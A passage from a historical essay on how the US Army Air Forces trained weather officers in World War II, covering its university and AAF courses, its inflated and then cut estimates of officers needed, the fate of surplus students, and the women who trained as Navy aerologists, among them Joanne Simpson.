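The C column adds up to the roughly 27 hours that classes should have taken, but the B column adds up to only 20. Walters lists the subjects "briefly" and has probably left something out.

The B course had two terms, one of 15 weeks and one of 11. Examinations and delays took up about four of these weeks, leaving 22 for study. The C course had four 12-week terms. The first two were more elementary, and the last two were at the level of the B course.

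The C course was supposed to take high-school graduates from college algebra through calculus to differential equations in 48 weeks. In mechanics they were to reach Stokes's theorem, which equates the flow of air round a closed loop with the total spin of the air inside it. Dynamic meteorology relies on results of this kind, and Rossby had derived his wave formula by following the spin of the air as it moves north or south. Science students would ordinarily take at least two years to learn this material.

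The subcommittee that wrote both curricula had seven members: three mathematicians, a physicist, a geographer, an English professor and the historian Bernard DeVoto. None was listed as a meteorologist, which fits Rossby's complaint that the preparatory courses lacked meteorological leadership. General Howard had objected to the humanities on the C course, which were seven hours of English and history, but they had some practical justification because the weather service needed officers who could write and speak clearly.

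The colleges could interpret the outlines fairly freely, and no one had to revise them. The lack of revision is weak evidence that the outlines were good, because the courses ended before anyone could see how the students performed as forecasters. Only students from the first B class, which finished in September 1943, went on to the A course.

### The AAF's own school

The Directorate originally planned a centre at Grand Rapids to assemble and equip whole weather units before they went overseas. As the shortage of officers grew, the AAF turned it into a school for individuals, to reduce the load on the universities and its other technical schools. The school taught the A course and also trained enlisted observers, forecasters and radiosonde operators.

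At its peak the school had about 3,600 students and a staff of about 400. Walters calls it the largest school devoted only to weather training in American history. The staff thought the site ideal because they had arranged the classrooms, laboratories, barracks and drill grounds for weather training. The AAF closed the school after less than a year, when its first cadet class graduated in September 1943, and moved the second class to Chanute Field, where a third class started in October.

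The Grand Rapids school's teachers came mostly from the same places as the universities' teachers, and all of them had university training in meteorology. The American Council on Education, which advised colleges on how to credit military courses, recommended the same credit for the Grand Rapids course as for the universities' course. According to McNeal, who had run the teaching at Grand Rapids and had reason to be proud of it, the Council recommended no more credit than that for any Army school course. Still, the equal credit is a fair sign that outsiders did not think the school inferior.

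### Finding teachers

Teachers were easy to find in 1940, when the universities' own professors lectured and promising recent graduates ran the laboratories. After the classes grew at the start of 1943, the schools hired civilians from the Weather Bureau and borrowed weather officers. They also kept a few of the best students from each class, who were commissioned and stayed to teach the next one. Grand Rapids ran a special cadet class for future instructors. A junior instructor might therefore know little more than the A course, while senior instructors had done considerable advanced work.

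New York University wanted one instructor for every 20 students and thought it was doing well if it could maintain that while the classes grew. It later did better:

| Date | Students per instructor at New York University |
|---|---|
| July 1943 | 14 |
| October 1943 | 11 |
| May 1944 | 8 |

The AAF's school went from 20 students per instructor at Grand Rapids to about 12 at Chanute. These averages don't show how much lectures differed from laboratory classes. The ratio also improved late, when recruiting had stopped and the AAF no longer needed many more officers.

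Officers in the field complained that the universities were keeping the "cream" of each class to teach. The universities admitted this but argued that cadets should learn from the ablest young men in the service. They suggested that the AAF send good officers back from the field to replace teachers who had never worked at a station, but the AAF did so in only a few cases.

The arrangement made some sense while the classes were growing, since a good instructor could improve the work of dozens of forecasters. But it meant that people who had never forecast for a squadron were teaching others to do it. The instructors also objected that officers in the field were promoted much faster. The UMC raised this with the Weather Wing, and late in 1943 the AAF adopted a fairer policy.

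In March 1943 the UMC proposed giving each university two extra officers, so that two of its instructors could always be away on two-month tours at weather stations. The AAF could not spare the men, so it sent instructors to the field for short visits instead, usually between terms. The schools also sometimes exchanged teachers.

### Complaints from the stations

Early in 1943 Colonel H. H. Bassett, the acting Director of Weather, collected criticisms of university-trained officers from inspectors and from the field. The scientific criticisms were that few officers could analyse upper-air flow in the tropics and that many knew too little about the observers' work. The practical criticisms were that many officers struggled to explain a forecast to a pilot, relied too heavily on some of the data and neglected the rest, lacked curiosity and drive, and did not know how to fill in the service's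 forms. Bassett wanted "a well-rounded weather officer who can run a weather station" and produce a good forecast under almost any condition.

He was collecting complaints, so we can't tell how common these faults were. But the officers then in the field had taken the course before the expansion of January 1943, so neither the 33-week timetable nor the biggest lectures can have caused the faults. A course that was mostly classroom chart work seems to have left these gaps even when the classes were smaller.

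AAF headquarters first proposed a 30-hour course on running a station. The universities replied that they had neither the instruments nor staff with station experience to teach it properly. McNeal suggested teaching it to graduates at Grand Rapids instead. Headquarters answered that it needed officers too urgently to spare even a week, and that the universities should build model weather stations where cadets could practise.

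Officers had been discussing model stations since late 1942. The chief of the Operations Division had objected that a station needed 100 people, as well as teletype machines that were already scarce. Lieutenant Colonel W. H. Neal of the Directorate answered that the cadets could staff it themselves, with their instructors and one enlisted observer. The Directorate ordered the stations in January 1943, but by March there were none, possibly because the AAF was reorganising its weather service. The training office at headquarters then had to answer the same objections again.

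Chicago and New York University had weather stations by the summer of 1943, and the other three universities had them by autumn. Each station had at least 1,000 square feet, with a display room, an analysis room and an office. Weather reports were secret in wartime, so the AAF counted each station as a regular installation of the Weather Wing and made its staff responsible for security.

New York University ran its station in three six-hour shifts a day. Half of each group acted as forecasters and half as observers, and at the end of the shift they discussed the day's work with the weather officer on duty. At UCLA a cadet spent four days in the station and moved up from observer to forecaster.

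The model stations were a sensible idea, but they opened late and cadets spent little time in them. A cadet at New York University worked three shifts, a total of 18 hours, or about 1.5 per cent of his class time. The large class that started in January 1943 graduated in early September, probably before the stations at MIT, Caltech and UCLA opened. The staff at Grand Rapids thought model stations impractical and instead gave cadets 108 hours of observers' work and station procedure, using equipment from their enlisted courses.

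In June 1943 the UMC set up a subcommittee to press for a fourth term of 11 weeks, devoted to practice. The Weather Wing and the Training Command supported it. The training office at headquarters refused because it had just decided not to lengthen any AAF technical course. The commander of the UCLA detachment appealed, reporting that an officer in charge of a station spent about half his time on administration. He said cadets at UCLA and Caltech were learning a little administration in their free hours, which was bad for morale. The office replied that stations could correct any deficiencies before the men went overseas.

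This was a poor decision. A few months earlier, headquarters had refused even a week of extra training because the need for officers was urgent. By June 1943 it had lowered its estimate of how many officers it needed and could have kept the cadets longer. Instead, it applied a general rule to a course whose graduates had a known weakness.

### One region or the whole world

Chicago had emphasised tropical weather from the start, and Rossby wanted the other universities to specialise too, under an overall plan to balance their specialties. He got his chance in the summer of 1943, when the training office told the universities to spend up to half the laboratory time in synoptic meteorology on one part of the world.

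To do this well, the universities needed to know where their cadets would serve, and nobody could tell them. They also needed weather data from the war zones. Air intelligence agreed to release some, provided it was not too detailed. The universities went ahead by guesswork, with the Weather Wing's encouragement.

That October a conference of weather officers at the Wing's headquarters reversed the policy. They said the service needed men "well-grounded in basic knowledge applicable to the entire world", who could learn about a region once they were there, or at a special school such as the one Chicago ran in Puerto Rico for tropical weather. Rossby protested that nobody could master the whole world's weather in 33 weeks, but that a cadet could learn a great deal about one area.

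He was probably right about what a cadet could learn. But a cadet who had studied the Aleutians and was then sent to Italy would have wasted much of his laboratory time. As long as the AAF could not predict postings, the general course was the safer choice.

One special option worked because the AAF knew in advance what job the men would do. In the summer of 1943 the Chemical Warfare Service asked for about 125 officers with meteorological training. Four of the schools chose cadets with chemistry degrees and excused them from some of the theory. At MIT, these cadets skipped long-range forecasting and studied turbulence near the ground, which affects how gas spreads.

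### The forecasting test of 1944

Much of the praise for the courses came from people who had helped to run them. Walters cites a 1945 article by the educator Eldon Johnson, who praised the careful selection of students, the planned curriculum, the professors' control of the academic work and the frequent conferences. He was probably the Eldon Johnson who had handled much of the UMC's correspondence with the colleges.

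A more objective check came in the spring of 1944. The weather service regularly tested its forecasters in the United States by comparing their short-range forecasts with the weather that followed. That February, headquarters ordered the five universities and Chanute to give the same test to their A course students and instructors. Between early April and early June, each participant had to submit at least three forecasts a week, each covering pressure, temperature, cloud base height, visibility, and rain or snow in six-hour periods.

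Three of the six schools did better than the average field station, and Chanute did best of all.

The test had several weaknesses. New York University and MIT ran short of forms and could not test everyone, and Walters does not say how they chose who took part. The schools' results included instructors as well as students, which probably raised the scores. If each school forecast for its own district, some had easier weather to predict than others. Walters reports no scores, so we can't tell how large Chanute's lead was.

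Even so, it is encouraging that half the schools beat the average station, since most of their students had never worked as forecasters and the stations' men forecast every day. Chanute's lead also makes it hard to argue that only a university could teach the A course. Its cadets had an extra hour of class a day and more practice in observing. Either might explain the result, but so might chance.

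Bassett's critics had complained about more than forecasting, and the test did not measure whether an officer could brief a pilot, run a station or cope with the tropics. In May 1944, while the test was under way, Chanute started an advanced course for experienced forecasters, many of them back from overseas. Several officers in the first class complained that the teaching was too elementary and repeated theory from the old cadet course. They also said that the instructors, who were A course graduates, had no field experience and that many were of "poor calibre". The school replied that some of the complainers had only wanted a trip home. A conference at Chanute in June 1945 nevertheless recommended using officers with overseas experience as instructors as far as possible.

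## How the estimate of officers needed rose to 10,000 and then collapsed

The courses grew quickly because the AAF kept raising its estimate of how many weather officers it would need. Between the summer of 1940 and the end of 1942, the target rose from 40 cadets to 10,000 officers. In May 1943, when nearly 8,000 students were already taking the A, B and C courses, headquarters cut the target by more than half.

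### From 40 cadets to 10,000 officers

At first the Air Corps worked out its needs by counting posts. Early in 1940 its combat organisation, the GHQ Air Force, needed a trained officer for each of its 17 weather sections but had only four. It asked the Air Corps to send 12 officers a year to study meteorology instead of eight. By the middle of the year expansion plans called for 31 weather officers by April 1941, close to the 30 cadets the weather staff first proposed to train. Within weeks Arnold raised the proposed number of cadets to 40 and then 150.

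| Date | Target | Who set it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1940 | 40 cadets | Arnold, up from his staff's 30 | 31 posts planned in combat units |
| August 1940 | 150 cadets | Arnold and his staff | the July count, which put the Army 175 forecasters short, and the places the universities had |
| February 1942 | 1,000 officers | AAF officials | 115 tactical groups that would need forecasts |
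| September 1942 | 4,000 officers | AAF officials | not recorded |
| Late 1942 | 10,000 officers by early 1945 | AAF headquarters | McClelland's report from Britain, and plans for 273 groups |
| May 1943 | 4,500 officers, enough through 1944 | Major General Barney Giles | fewer posts for weather officers, above all in squadrons |

The early 1942 estimate of 1,000 officers came to about nine for each group, which usually had three or four squadrons. The late 1942 estimate of 10,000 came to about 37 for each group. At the earlier ratio, 273 groups would have needed about 2,400 officers. Some increase in the ratio was reasonable, because many weather officers served at stations that belonged to no group. But the number of weather regions, each with its own squadron to run the stations, grew about 2.4 times, from eight in late 1941 to 19 at the end of 1942. The planned number of groups grew by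 the same proportion, while the estimate of officers grew tenfold.

The figure of 10,000 goes back to the autumn of 1942, when McClelland returned from a trip to Britain convinced that the weather service needed far more officers. Headquarters used his report to draw up a schedule that called for 1,350 officers by June 1943, about 3,500 by September, about 5,000 by January 1944 and 10,000 by early 1945. Walters does not record how these numbers were calculated. McClelland then asked H. G. Houghton of MIT how far the universities could expand. In November they agreed to take 1,750 cadets at once, and the class started in January.

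### What the classes could supply

The A classes grew as the estimates rose. In the following figures from Walters, the running total counts everyone who had started, including those who later failed.

| Start | Cadets entering the A course | Where | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1940 | 116 | five universities | 116 |
| July 1941 | 182 | five universities | 298 |
| March 1942 | 440 | five universities | 738 |
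| September 1942 | 400 | Chicago, New York University, UCLA | 1,138 |
| January 1943 | about 2,340 | five universities, Grand Rapids | about 3,470 |
| March 1943 | 887 | Grand Rapids | about 4,360 |
| June 1943 | 500 | three universities | about 4,860 |
| October 1943 | about 1,870 | five universities, Chanute Field | about 6,730 |

The January class would qualify in September 1943, so the AAF could come close to its target of 3,500 officers for that month. It could also have most of the 5,000 due by January 1944. But the schedule then required another 5,000 in a single year, and the AAF was counting on the B and C courses to supply them.

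The AAF planned courses for many more people than its target of 10,000. It intended to start 2,500 C students in February 1943, 3,000 B students in March, 5,000 C students in May, and another 5,000 every four months after that. Together with the cadets already in the A course by March, the classes planned up to May would have supplied nearly 15,000 people in time to qualify by January 1945, the deadline for all 10,000. Walters mentions no allowance for failures that would explain the margin. C students who started in September 1943 could not have qualified until about May 1945, after the deadline.

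### The revision of May 1943

In early May 1943, the headquarters office for operations, commitments and requirements issued a new manning table, a list of the jobs in each kind of unit. It removed the weather officer from nearly every tactical squadron and cut the number of weather officers at stations, in weather sections and at squadron headquarters. The office estimated that the AAF would need about 800 fewer weather officers at the end of 1943 than it had expected.

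Giles, who led the office, went further and argued that by the end of the year the AAF would have enough weather officers to last through 1944. He put the number at 4,500, counting the men due to graduate in December.

The old schedule had called for 5,000 officers by January 1944, so the two estimates were fairly close for 1943. They differed for 1944, when the old schedule doubled the number of officers and Giles saw no need for any more. Nearly everyone who would have qualified that year was in a preparatory course or had not yet started one. When the revision came out, about 2,750 cadets were taking the A course, 1,600 the B course and 3,500 the C course.

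*The AAF Weather Service* points out that Giles did not allow for a possible expansion in 1945, but judges his figure far more accurate than any that planners had used since the early days of the emergency. His figure may still have been too high. Reports reaching headquarters later in 1943 indicated that the new manning table still authorised well over twice as many weather officers as field units needed. But these reports described the need at the time, before the invasion of France and the heaviest fighting in the Pacific. By the spring of 1945 the AAF operated about 900 weather stations, more than 600 of them outside the continental United States.

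### Twenty months to qualify

A high-school graduate who started the C course at Amherst on 15 February 1943 would finish it on 12 February 1944. The A course would then take about eight months, including breaks between terms, so he would become a weather officer in October 1944, 20 months after he began.

Headquarters issued its revision in about his twelfth week, when he had probably got no further than algebra and trigonometry. In September, headquarters decided that the last A class would start on 4 October, four months before he could have joined one. He continued preparing for the A course for the rest of his year, after it had stopped taking students.

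The longer the course, the further ahead the AAF had to forecast how many officers it would need. A cadet who already knew calculus and started the A course in January 1943 was ready in September, eight months later. A B student who started in March 1943 could qualify in June 1944, after 15 months. The C course took 20 months, and the planners could not forecast nearly that far ahead. They had replaced their estimate of 1,000 officers after about seven months, 4,000 after about three, and 10,000 after about six.

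Shortening the course would have helped more than a better forecast of the number of officers needed, since nobody in 1942 could have known much about the air war of late 1944. Rossby and the AAF's Military Personnel Division opposed the C course, but nobody seems to have objected that the need might change before the first students finished.

### Why the estimate was too high

*The AAF Weather Service* gives several reasons for what it calls a "costly blunder". The staff officers had no experience of this kind of work, they misjudged how to organise weather services in combat zones, they were competing for scarce men, and the whole AAF was expanding extraordinarily fast.

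The misjudgment about organisation is the easiest to trace. The planners had assumed that each squadron needed its own weather officer. With three or four squadrons in each group, the 273 groups would have had about 820 to 1,090 squadrons, so one officer per squadron would roughly account for the 800 posts that headquarters cut. Experience overseas suggested that squadrons did not need their own officers, probably because squadrons of the same group often shared an airfield and one station could brief them all. But 800 is only about a seventh of the gap between 10,000 and 4,500, so the other reasons must explain the rest.

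One reason may be that the AAF had no reliable way to add up its needs. In the middle of 1943 the Weather Wing, which ran the weather stations, predicted a shortage of 3,375 enlisted observers by the end of 1944. The training office at headquarters answered that under a new table of organisation there would be a surplus of 6,518, a difference of nearly 10,000 men. Walters concludes that the AAF generally trained observers without any systematic estimate of how many it needed. It does not seem to have done much better with officers. When the training office was deciding that summer what to do with the B students, the personnel office refused to estimate how many weather officers the AAF would need in future.

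Competition for recruits also encouraged high estimates. The AAF had won its exception to the ban on volunteers by arguing that its need was urgent. An office that asked for too few men might not get a second chance, while any criticism for asking for too many would come later. The universities and colleges had no reason to object, since the students filled their classrooms.

### Closing the courses

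The revision surprised the training officers, who took more than four months to settle what it meant. The UMC discussed the surplus students at a meeting in Pasadena early in June but made no decision. By then, recruits for the C course were accumulating at basic training centres, so the training office had the Army screen them for the Army Specialized Training Program.

The training office still thought the war might create a need for more weather officers within a year or two, so it persuaded the officials of that program to agree to set up a preparatory course in meteorology if it did. They never had to, but the arrangement was a sensible precaution that cost almost nothing.

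In July the office ordered the colleges to start no more B or C classes. Judging by when the last classes finished, the colleges had started one more of each around the end of May, about three weeks after the revision. The office let every class already under way finish on schedule.

The decision on the A course took longer. On 10 September Rossby, who had become a consultant to the office of the Secretary of War, wrote to Giles, now Chief of the Air Staff. He proposed continuing the course through the winter and sending graduates the weather service didn't need into navigation, flight control, piloting or communications, where knowledge of meteorology would be useful. Giles was inclined to agree, although he had cut the estimate himself. The training office objected that the plan would produce a surplus of 2,350 weather officers when the AAF was already short of men.

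The training office had the better case, because the AAF already taught all its pilots, navigators and bombardiers the elements of meteorology, and eight months was a long time to spend on background. Rossby's proposal would also have kept the university departments full for another winter, which may have influenced him. On 17 September Giles decided that the class of 4 October would be the last. The AAF did take up part of Rossby's idea, sending about 200 of the cadets who graduated on 6 September to train as navigators.

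The AAF could have cancelled the October class too. In mid-September a survey by Giles's former office had found a very large surplus of weather officers. But the first B students were due to finish on the 18th. Colonel Chavasse, one of the training officials, had told the UMC in July that the AAF "had promised these boys a commission" and should keep the promise if it physically could. In August the training office had decided that students who wanted to become aircrew and were fit for it could do so, and the others would go on to the A course. Giles and Rossby insisted on keeping to this after the survey. The AAF therefore ran the last class partly to keep its promise, and knew when the class started that it would not need most of the graduates as forecasters.

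### What became of the B and C students

The remaining students had no A course to join. In late September headquarters sent out a Meteorological Screening Board, whose officers split into two groups that each visited about ten colleges. At each college an officer told the whole class why the AAF was ending the programme and what else the students could do. The officers then interviewed every student, noted his academic work, bearing and personality, and had him sign a form listing his first, second and third choices.

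By early October they had interviewed 6,119 men. The colleges had 5,100 B and C students that spring, and most of the B students had left by October, so the number interviewed is hard to explain unless the classes that began around the end of May started with far more men than finished. Two members of the board took the forms to Chicago and proposed an assignment for each man. Headquarters was so anxious to be fair that it insisted on making the final decisions itself.

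The last B class finished on 27 November 1943. The AAF sent 358 of its 609 students to train as communications cadets, which could still lead to a commission. Many of the others became weather observers, and a considerable number went into the Army Specialized Training Program, some against their wishes. By the following spring headquarters had lost interest and left the assignment of C students to the Training Command, which gave most of them their first choice. Walters lists the assignments of the last two C classes.

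| Assignment | Class of 11 March 1944 | Class of 28 May 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircrew cadet | 266 | 0 |
| Communications cadet | 227 | 0 |
| Weather observer (enlisted) | 75 | 216 |
| Radar training (enlisted) | 0 | 332 |
| Direction-finding training (enlisted) | 0 | 177 |
| Other | 38 | 28 |
| Total | 606 | 753 |

Four in five of the March class went into cadet training. None of the May class did, because the quotas for aircrew and communications cadets had filled up in late March. The May class had started the course around the end of May 1943, after the revision. The Training Command wanted to send these students to basic training centres and then to gunnery or technical training, but Headquarters refused and had a board interview them again about openings in electronics.

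The C students who became observers were at least close to the work they had volunteered for. The weather service had been eager to get them because they were unusually able and had shown an interest in the subject. When it later needed men to track balloons by radio direction-finding, which measures the wind at each height even above cloud, it chose these observers first.

### Rumours and explanations

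The AAF's February 1943 radio broadcast to recruit students described how German forecasters had predicted the fog and low cloud that protected the battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau from air attack. The Harvard Crimson reported this as an example of how meteorology was deciding the course of wars. Seven months later, students began to hear that the weather service did not want them.

Most of them heard the news as a rumour. Students in the B class that was about to finish told friends at other colleges that officers were encouraging the class to consider aircrew training instead. The officers in charge of the detachments wrote and telegraphed to ask what was happening, and were told that all classes would continue to their scheduled end. This was true, and it was all the training officials knew, but students still did not know whether they would become weather officers.

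At Denison University in Ohio, which the screening board visited on 25 September, someone wrote on a blackboard, "Remember that you are still non-com material." Another message listed the date of the visit with 7 December 1941 as a day that would live in infamy. Some students tried to fail. Most detachments reported that the standard of work dropped sharply and never fully recovered, and the UMC's uniform examinations showed the same pattern.

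The board complained of men who "had no desire to fight" or who saw the war as a chance for a free education. There may have been some such men, but the board's interviewers met the students while telling them that the AAF had changed its plans. Some students asked whether they could leave at once and start aircrew training, which suggests they were willing to fight. The board had to refuse because an earlier rule barred preparatory students from dropping out to become cadets elsewhere. The rule was meant to protect the supply of weather officers, and the AAF should have abolished it as soon as it had more than it needed.

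The UMC's Eldon Johnson wrote many letters to the colleges explaining the situation, and in November the committee held a conference on morale in Chicago. Some colleges wanted to make the course a more general education, now that it might not lead to weather work. Their argument had some merit, but the AAF and the UMC discouraged them.

The public also wanted an explanation, particularly in New York, where students at New York University had been talking about the closure. The Training Command told its New York public relations office to say that the AAF was changing the assignments because of an "acute need for certain other categories of specialists". Walters calls this "somewhat disingenuous". In early October the War Department issued its own statement, which left out this claim and praised the students' education and the opportunities open to them. Neither explanation mentioned that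 the AAF had overestimated its needs.

The last regular A classes graduated in June 1944. Some men who had failed the course protested that their circumstances had been unusual, and the AAF gave 32 of them a second chance in a class that began at Chanute in February 1944. The cadet programme ended when that class graduated in the autumn.

### The final count

According to *The AAF Weather Service*, the AAF trained about 6,200 weather officers and assigned more than 1,800 of them to other duties. About 4,400 therefore stayed in weather work, very close to the 4,500 that Giles had thought sufficient.

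The class sizes in Walters, with the 32 men at Chanute, add up to about 6,760, which would mean that roughly nine in ten cadets finished. This is only a rough check, because Walters gives the number who entered the universities in October 1943 as 1,400 in one chapter and 1,700 in another. Other published totals are easy to confuse with the 6,200:

- University of Chicago Magazine gives 6,000 American officers trained in meteorology, which is probably the same count in round numbers.
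- The 6,119 men whom the screening board interviewed were B and C students, and the AAF never made most of them weather officers.
- Walters also gives a total of 5,578 graduates between December 1943 and the end of the war, but this covers weather courses of every kind, including those for enlisted men.

The October 1943 class had about 1,870 cadets, almost the same as the number of officers the AAF could not use. If the AAF had started no more A classes after June 1943, and the same share of cadets had passed, it would have had about 4,500 weather officers. The men it reassigned also came from earlier classes. Fullmer (2015), a weather cadet commissioned in November 1943, recalls in his memoir that half his class went to New Jersey for Army intelligence training and the other half to weather stations in the United States.

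### Shortages and overages

When Giles criticised the programme in 1943, a weather officer replied that wars were lost through shortages, not overages. *The AAF Weather Service* quotes this as an example of how people thought in the first months of the war, but the argument is partly right.

Suppose that each officer too many costs *a* and each officer too few costs *b*. The cheapest plan is to train up to a number *N* at which

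$$P(\text{need} > N) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If a missing forecaster does nine times as much harm as a surplus one, the AAF should train officers until there is only a one-in-ten chance that it will need more, and it should expect to have too many most of the time. A bomber force that took off into weather nobody had forecast could lose crews and aircraft worth far more than eight months of a cadet's time, so planners in 1942 were right to aim high. A surplus after the war does not by itself prove they were mistaken.

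The argument defends only some of the planners' decisions. It justifies aiming above the likely need, but that requires some idea of the need, and the planners had only a single figure that changed every few months. The argument also depends on when the officers arrive. The shortage was worst in 1942 and early 1943, when Olds could not get forecasters for his new airfields, and a C student could not relieve it before October 1944. The argument is therefore much stronger for the A classes of 1942 and January 1943 than for the C course, and it does not apply at all to the October 1943 class, since the AAF knew of the surplus before that class began.

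The surplus also kept able men from branches that were short of them. Headquarters regarded the preparatory students as one of the finest pools of men in the Army, yet the AAF kept several thousand of them in classrooms for up to a year after it had begun to doubt that it needed them. Most of these students did learn mathematics and physics that helped them in radar, communications or flying, and the surplus weather officers took commissions and some scientific training to their new jobs. Having enough officers also made it easier for the weather service to bring men home after two years overseas and to run refresher courses for its forecasters.

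Late in 1944 the AAF had so many weather officers that even a small course was hard to justify, but it decided to keep one going for qualified aircrew so that it could expand training again if it ran short. The new course had 25 places, lasted 33 weeks and used the cadets' curriculum almost unchanged. Applicants needed a degree in mathematics or physics, and so few qualified that the first class did not start until February 1945. The AAF waived the degree for men who had finished the B or C course and had since become pilots, bombardiers or navigators. This gave the C students among them a way into the training they had volunteered for two years earlier.

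## Women, Black officers and the Navy's own training

The AAF kept widening its entry rules to find more cadets, but it made little use of qualified women or Black men. Walters discusses the Army's weather women, members of the Women's Army Corps, under enlisted training. The Navy did train women as weather officers, at the universities the AAF was using.

### The Navy's aerologists

The Navy called its forecasters aerologists because they concentrated on conditions aloft, Turner explains. It was short of them in 1940, and several Navy officers joined the Army's first university class that autumn, according to White. The number of men the Navy trained after that is hard to establish, partly because the universities' wartime totals combine the services. MIT's total, for example, seems to include 25 women from the Navy.

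The law allowed only men into the naval reserve until 30 July 1942, when Congress created a women's reserve, the WAVES (Women Accepted for Volunteer Emergency Service). Williams reports in *Women Ashore* that when the Navy asked its commands in December 1941 whether they could use women, nearly all of them said no. The Bureau of Aeronautics, which included the aerology section, was an exception. The personnel bureau estimated that 10,000 women would be enough, but the Bureau of Aeronautics immediately asked for 20,000 for itself, and more than 100,000 eventually served. The Navy's planners underestimated their needs about as badly as the AAF's overestimated theirs.

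A woman could become a WAVES officer if she had a college degree, or two years of college and suitable work experience. She received her commission at a midshipmen's school before the Navy sent her to study weather for nine months at MIT, UCLA or Chicago. An AAF cadet became an officer only if he passed the weather course, so he had more to lose by failing it. His course was also slightly shorter by then.

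Marguerite Hunold was one of the first women to take the MIT course. According to the National WWII Museum's *Marguerite Hunold and Weather Forecasting in the Aleutians*, she had earned a mathematics degree in 1933 and had worked since then as a secretary and stenographer for an insurance company. She joined the WAVES in October 1942, aged thirty, and in November 1943 reported to the naval air station at Sand Point in Seattle. There she forecast the weather for naval flyers between the Aleutian Islands and San Diego and briefed pilots.

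Congress did not let WAVES serve outside the 48 states until September 1944, so most women forecasters worked at air stations in those states. That October Hunold spent eleven days in the Aleutians and, as Navy men often did, prepared the weather report for each leg of the trip and then flew through the weather she had predicted.

Florence van Straten, another of the MIT women, had a doctorate in chemistry. According to Freeman's *A Pioneer in Naval Meteorology* (2010), the Navy first had her forecast wind gusts for airships, then moved her to headquarters to study how weather had affected naval battles. At the Coral Sea in May 1942, for instance, the American carriers hid in the cloud and rain of a front and attacked from there, but the Lexington was lost soon after they moved into clear weather. Freeman says that all 25 women in van Straten's group had advanced degrees. This is probably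 an overstatement if Hunold was in the group, since she seems to have had only a bachelor's degree.

The Navy also trained enlisted women as aerographer's mates at Lakehurst, New Jersey. They handled instruments, charts and observations, much as the AAF's enlisted observers did.

The published counts of women officers disagree:

- Freeman says that about 100 women qualified as Navy aerologists during the war.
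- University of Chicago Magazine's *A change of climate* also gives about 100, but as a share of the 6,000 American officers trained in meteorology.
- Williams says that more than 100 went to Chicago alone, besides those at MIT and UCLA.
- MIT News says that MIT's programme was the only one to include women.

If Williams is right about where the women studied, MIT News must be wrong. Williams may have given the total for all the universities as Chicago's, which would make her figure consistent with the first two. The women were probably all in the Navy, in which case they were in addition to the AAF's 6,200 weather officers and equal to less than 2 per cent of that number.

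### Joanne Simpson

The University of Chicago also recruited women students to teach the cadets. Joanne Simpson, then Joanne Gerould, was an undergraduate who belonged to the student flying club and had to take a meteorology course to get her pilot's licence. She made an appointment with Rossby, and in NASA Earth Observatory's *Joanne Simpson* she recalls that ten minutes later she was in the programme as a "teacher-in-training". Six other women joined with her. *Oral history interview with Joanne Simpson* (Simpson, 2000) also describes a spell teaching Army and Navy officers at New York University. She was about twenty, younger than many of her cadets.

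In *Interview of Joanne Simpson* (LeMone, 1989), Simpson said she had wanted to leave college and enlist, but both her parents objected. Teaching cadets let her finish her degree and still help in the war. As the war was ending she considered medical school, but found that there were no scholarships for women and that nobody would lend her the money. She stayed in meteorology because she was already finishing a master's degree in it and thought this gave her a better chance of supporting herself than starting again in another field. She told LeMone that she became devoted to the subject only in 1947.

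By then a faculty adviser had told her and two other women that no woman had ever taken a doctorate in meteorology, that none ever would, and that nobody would hire one who did. Rossby had been quick to take her on when he needed teachers and had supervised her master's degree, but he too saw no future for women in the field. She had also lost her part-time job as a laboratory instructor and research assistant on the day she married Victor Starr, one of the institute's meteorologists, because the university did not employ married couples.

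She then wrote to every college and university in the Chicago area, offering to teach meteorology. Most did not reply. The head of physics at the Illinois Institute of Technology eventually called to ask whether she could teach physics, because veterans studying at government expense had filled his classes. The job paid $1,100 a year, which did not cover her babysitters, so she borrowed from her mother. But staff could take courses free, and she did most of her graduate work in physics and engineering there. She later thought this had served her better than a paid place in graduate school would have.

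In 1947 Simpson took a course in tropical meteorology from Herbert Riehl, who had just received his doctorate. He described an expedition that had flown through small trade-wind clouds near Puerto Rico and measured the air inside and outside them. Henry Stommel, an oceanographer, had deduced from the readings that the clouds drew in a good deal of drier air from their surroundings as they rose. Simpson decided at once to work on clouds. Her mother was a friend of the meteorologist Bernhard Haurwitz, who was analysing the expedition's data at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, and he gave Simpson summer work there. Riehl agreed to supervise her thesis but warned her that he knew no more about the topic than he had taught in two weeks. Rossby remarked that clouds would be a good subject "for a little girl to study", since few people were interested in them.

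She received her doctorate in 1949. University of Chicago Magazine calls her the first woman to hold one in meteorology, but Meltsner (2017), in *A Passion for Clouds Part II*, calls her the first American woman to do so, which is the safer claim.

In 1951 Simpson took a pay cut to move to Woods Hole because she wanted to do research in the field. The Navy lent the laboratory an aircraft. Women could not sail on the laboratory's research ships, and some of the men tried to keep them off the plane too. The director, Columbus Iselin, and the Office of Naval Research replied that there would be no plane without her. She flew as senior scientist, and from June 1952 her group measured clouds near Puerto Rico. The measurements showed that growing clouds are warmer and moister than the air around them, and so rise by their own buoyancy, which Riehl had doubted for years. In 1954 she published one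 of the first mathematical models of a cumulus cloud. She later became the first woman president of the American Meteorological Society, according to Colby News' *High Flyer*.

### The women after the war

Few of the others had such careers. Freeman reports that the Navy cut its aerology department sharply after the war and many of its members took civilian posts, but that employers discouraged women from applying. Van Straten was an exception. She kept working for the Navy as a civilian physicist, and from 1948 to 1962 she headed the section that set the technical requirements of its weather service.

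Congress made the WAVES permanent in June 1948, but limited women to 2 per cent of the regular Navy and capped their promotion. The Navy kept them mostly for clerical work. Williams believes, on evidence she calls anecdotal, that most of the women who had done technical or scientific work for the Navy never used those skills again.

The Weather Bureau also recruited women during the war. It had only two on its observing and forecasting staff at the time of Pearl Harbor, according to Senesac's *On the Front Lines of Change*. In 1942 it announced that qualified women were now welcome "into many places where they were not encouraged even last year". By 1945 more than 900 women had found jobs there, but as clerks or junior observers. Senesac writes that their numbers kept growing, but gives no later figures. Passport to Knowledge's *World War II and the Broadening of Opportunities* says instead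 that most of the women in meteorology went back to their homes and families when the men returned.

It also describes several who stayed. Hazel Tatro, who first trained in the WAVES, joined the Bureau in 1945, earned a meteorology degree on one of its scholarships, and in 1964 became the first woman to run a Weather Bureau office. Bernice Ackerman, who had been a WAVES weather observer and briefed flyers, earned a degree at Chicago in 1948 and a doctorate in 1965, and became a cloud physicist. Both needed a degree after the war to advance.

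### The Tuskegee weather officers

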